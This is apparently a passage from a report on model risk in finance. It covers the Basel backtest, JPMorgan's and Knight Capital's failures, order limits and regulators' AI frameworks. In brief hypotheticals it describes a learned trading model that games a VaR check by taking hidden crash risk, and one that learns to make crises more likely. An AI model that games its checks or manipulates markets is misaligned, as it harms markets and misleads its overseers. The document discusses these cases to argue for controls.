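OSFI expects a bank to set monitoring thresholds in advance and to have a contingency plan for a model that deteriorates or fails. For this model, the bank could check each day whether the factors that best fit real prices lie outside the arbitrage-free polygon, as they did on five days in 2020, and switch to a simpler model if they do.

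Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority doubts that banks check such models often enough. Its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) suggests that six months between checks may be too long for a model that recalibrates itself. If a model raises a parameter by 0.5% every trading day, each change looks unimportant, but the parameter rises by 87% over the roughly 125 trading days in six months. The regulator therefore recommends tracking the total effect of small changes. It also suggests approving a fallback model in advance, since a learned model may deteriorate too abruptly to repair in time.

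The same presentation reports that some firms did not follow their own policies. For example, a firm might have a policy of rating every AI model as at least medium complexity, but rate some as low in its list of models. The presentation also says that SHAP and similar tools can mislead validators when a model's inputs are correlated. The study of glucose predictions had the same weakness. Option prices at neighbouring strikes are strongly correlated, so a validator may learn more by changing several prices together in a realistic way and watching the output.

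### The Basel backtest

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. If a bank's VaR is €10 million, a day on which it loses more than that is an exception. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank capital, counts exceptions over 250 trading days. A correct model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in that time (250 × 0.01).

| Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the model is correct | Capital multiplier, 1996 version |
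|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 4 |

The chances assume that exceptions are independent. In a simplified calculation, a bank with an average VaR of €10 million holds €30 million of capital if it has up to four exceptions and €34 million if it has five. If it has ten or more, it holds €40 million and its supervisor presumes the model is faulty. The committee's newer standard keeps the three zones but uses multipliers from 1.5 to 2.

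The test misses many bad models because 250 days is a short period. If losses exceed VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as the model predicts, the bank still has a 44% chance of four or fewer exceptions.

A larger problem is that the test ignores the size of the losses. A bank with exceptions of €11 million, €12 million and €13 million gets the same result as one with exceptions of €11 million, €12 million and €900 million.

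A trading program could pass this test while taking an enormous risk. For example, it might earn €1 million a day by selling insurance against a crash that happens on one day in 200 and costs €150 million. The crash has a daily probability of 0.5%, so the 1% VaR leaves it out. The bank should expect 1.25 exceptions in 250 days, and it has about a 99% chance of staying at four or fewer. A hedging network penalised during training only for high VaR could learn to take this position.

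The newer Basel standard bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. In the example that is about €29 million, because the crash makes up a fifth of those days. The backtest still counts VaR exceptions, so it checks the size of the largest losses no better than before.

### JPMorgan's changed risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. Other traders called the man behind the huge positions the "London Whale". The case shows what can happen when a bank changes the model that measures its risk, although it did not involve a learned dynamics model.

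In January 2012, the portfolio helped push the bank over its VaR limit. At the end of the month, the bank introduced a new VaR model for the office that held the portfolio. According to a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the new model cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach. The traders continued trading, and the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by late March.

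JPMorgan's own 2013 report on the losses found that the new model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of its old and new values instead of their average, which halved every measured change. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The error made the market look much less volatile than it was.

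SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months, and the bank's internal reviewers had approved the model. A reviewer could have found the error by recalculating one change by hand.

The case also shows that a limit that depends on a model can loosen when the model changes. Under the new model, JPMorgan could hold about twice as many of the same positions within an unchanged VaR limit. A limit on the portfolio's size would not have loosened, but JPMorgan's report found that the portfolio had no limits of its own. A safety filter can loosen in the same way if retraining makes its model underestimate danger.

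### Limits on orders

Rules on orders work like safety filters with simple checks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule, 15c3-5, in 2010 for brokers that send orders to exchanges. The broker's system must reject an order before sending it if its price or size is outside set limits, if it appears to be a duplicate, or if it would take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital threshold. The broker must control these checks itself, so a hedge fund that trades with a learned model cannot switch them off.

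The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, has applied since 2018 and is more detailed:

| Control | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders too far from the market price | Many orders can move the price in small steps |
| Maximum order value and volume | Blocks very large orders | Many small orders can add up |
| Limit on repeated executions | Stops a strategy until a person restarts it | A fault can do damage before the limit |
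| Kill function | Cancels all unexecuted orders at once | The firm keeps the positions it already has |

Firms must also test their algorithms away from live markets and check that their systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. When they first release an algorithm, they must cap its orders and positions. Real-time monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

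The law makes these hard constraints, but the firm chooses most of the numbers. Under a limit of €1 million per order, a program that sends 1,000 orders a minute can still build up a €1 billion position in one minute, so a limit on the total position is also essential.

An order check is one of the easiest parts of a trading system to prove correct, since it consists of a few comparisons. A proof could show that no order above the limit gets through, whatever the learned model proposes. The firm would still have to run the tests in RTS 6.

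### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of old code that it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The case did not involve a learned dynamics model.

The SEC's 2013 order describes how Knight accidentally reactivated old code. Knight installed new software on its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on the old code, so the flag started the old code on the missed server. That code could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

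While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling over 397 million shares. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would have blocked few of them, if any. Knight ended up with long positions of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions collected, but the limit was not connected to any system that could stop orders. At the average rate at which the positions grew, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which started the old code there too.

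The Market Access Rule was already in force, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges. A proof that the new software was correct would not have prevented the loss, because the faulty server was running different code. An independent limit on total exposure would have limited the loss whichever code or model sent the orders.

### Supervisors' findings on AI in trading

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess the generative and agentic AI that SR 26-2 leaves out, including AI used in market activities. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that, under the framework, risk depends on what a system may do and how much harm it could cause. A simple program that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

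The OCC's AI supervisory framework creates no new requirements for banks. It has four illustrative risk levels but does not assign fixed controls to each. It discusses limits on permitted use and kill switches for agents that act incorrectly, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping records good enough to reconstruct important actions and having procedures to reverse harmful ones. Reversing trades is often expensive, as Knight Capital found when it had to get rid of billions of dollars of unwanted positions.

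Similar models can cause trouble together even if every bank controls its own model well. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way during a crisis, making price falls worse. It also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

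Suppose ten firms use models that each sell €50 million of a share after its price falls by 2%, and each sale lowers the price by 0.3%. One firm's sale would have little effect, but if all ten sell, the price falls by a further 3%, which is enough to trigger the same rule again. Testing one model on past prices would not reveal this, because the other nine models were not trading at the time. Order limits might not prevent it, since every sale could be within its firm's limits.

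Exchanges have a cruder safeguard that does not depend on any firm's model. US exchanges halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. A halt gives people time to intervene, but the models may all generate sell orders again when trading resumes.

Current model guidance addresses only part of this problem. The Federal Reserve tells each bank to consider how its own models depend on shared data, assumptions and methods, and the Prudential Regulation Authority warns that using identical AI techniques across several portfolios can increase a firm's total risk. A bank could simulate other sellers that follow the same rule, but it does not know what its competitors use. Supervisors can find out more easily because they can ask many banks about their models, data and suppliers.
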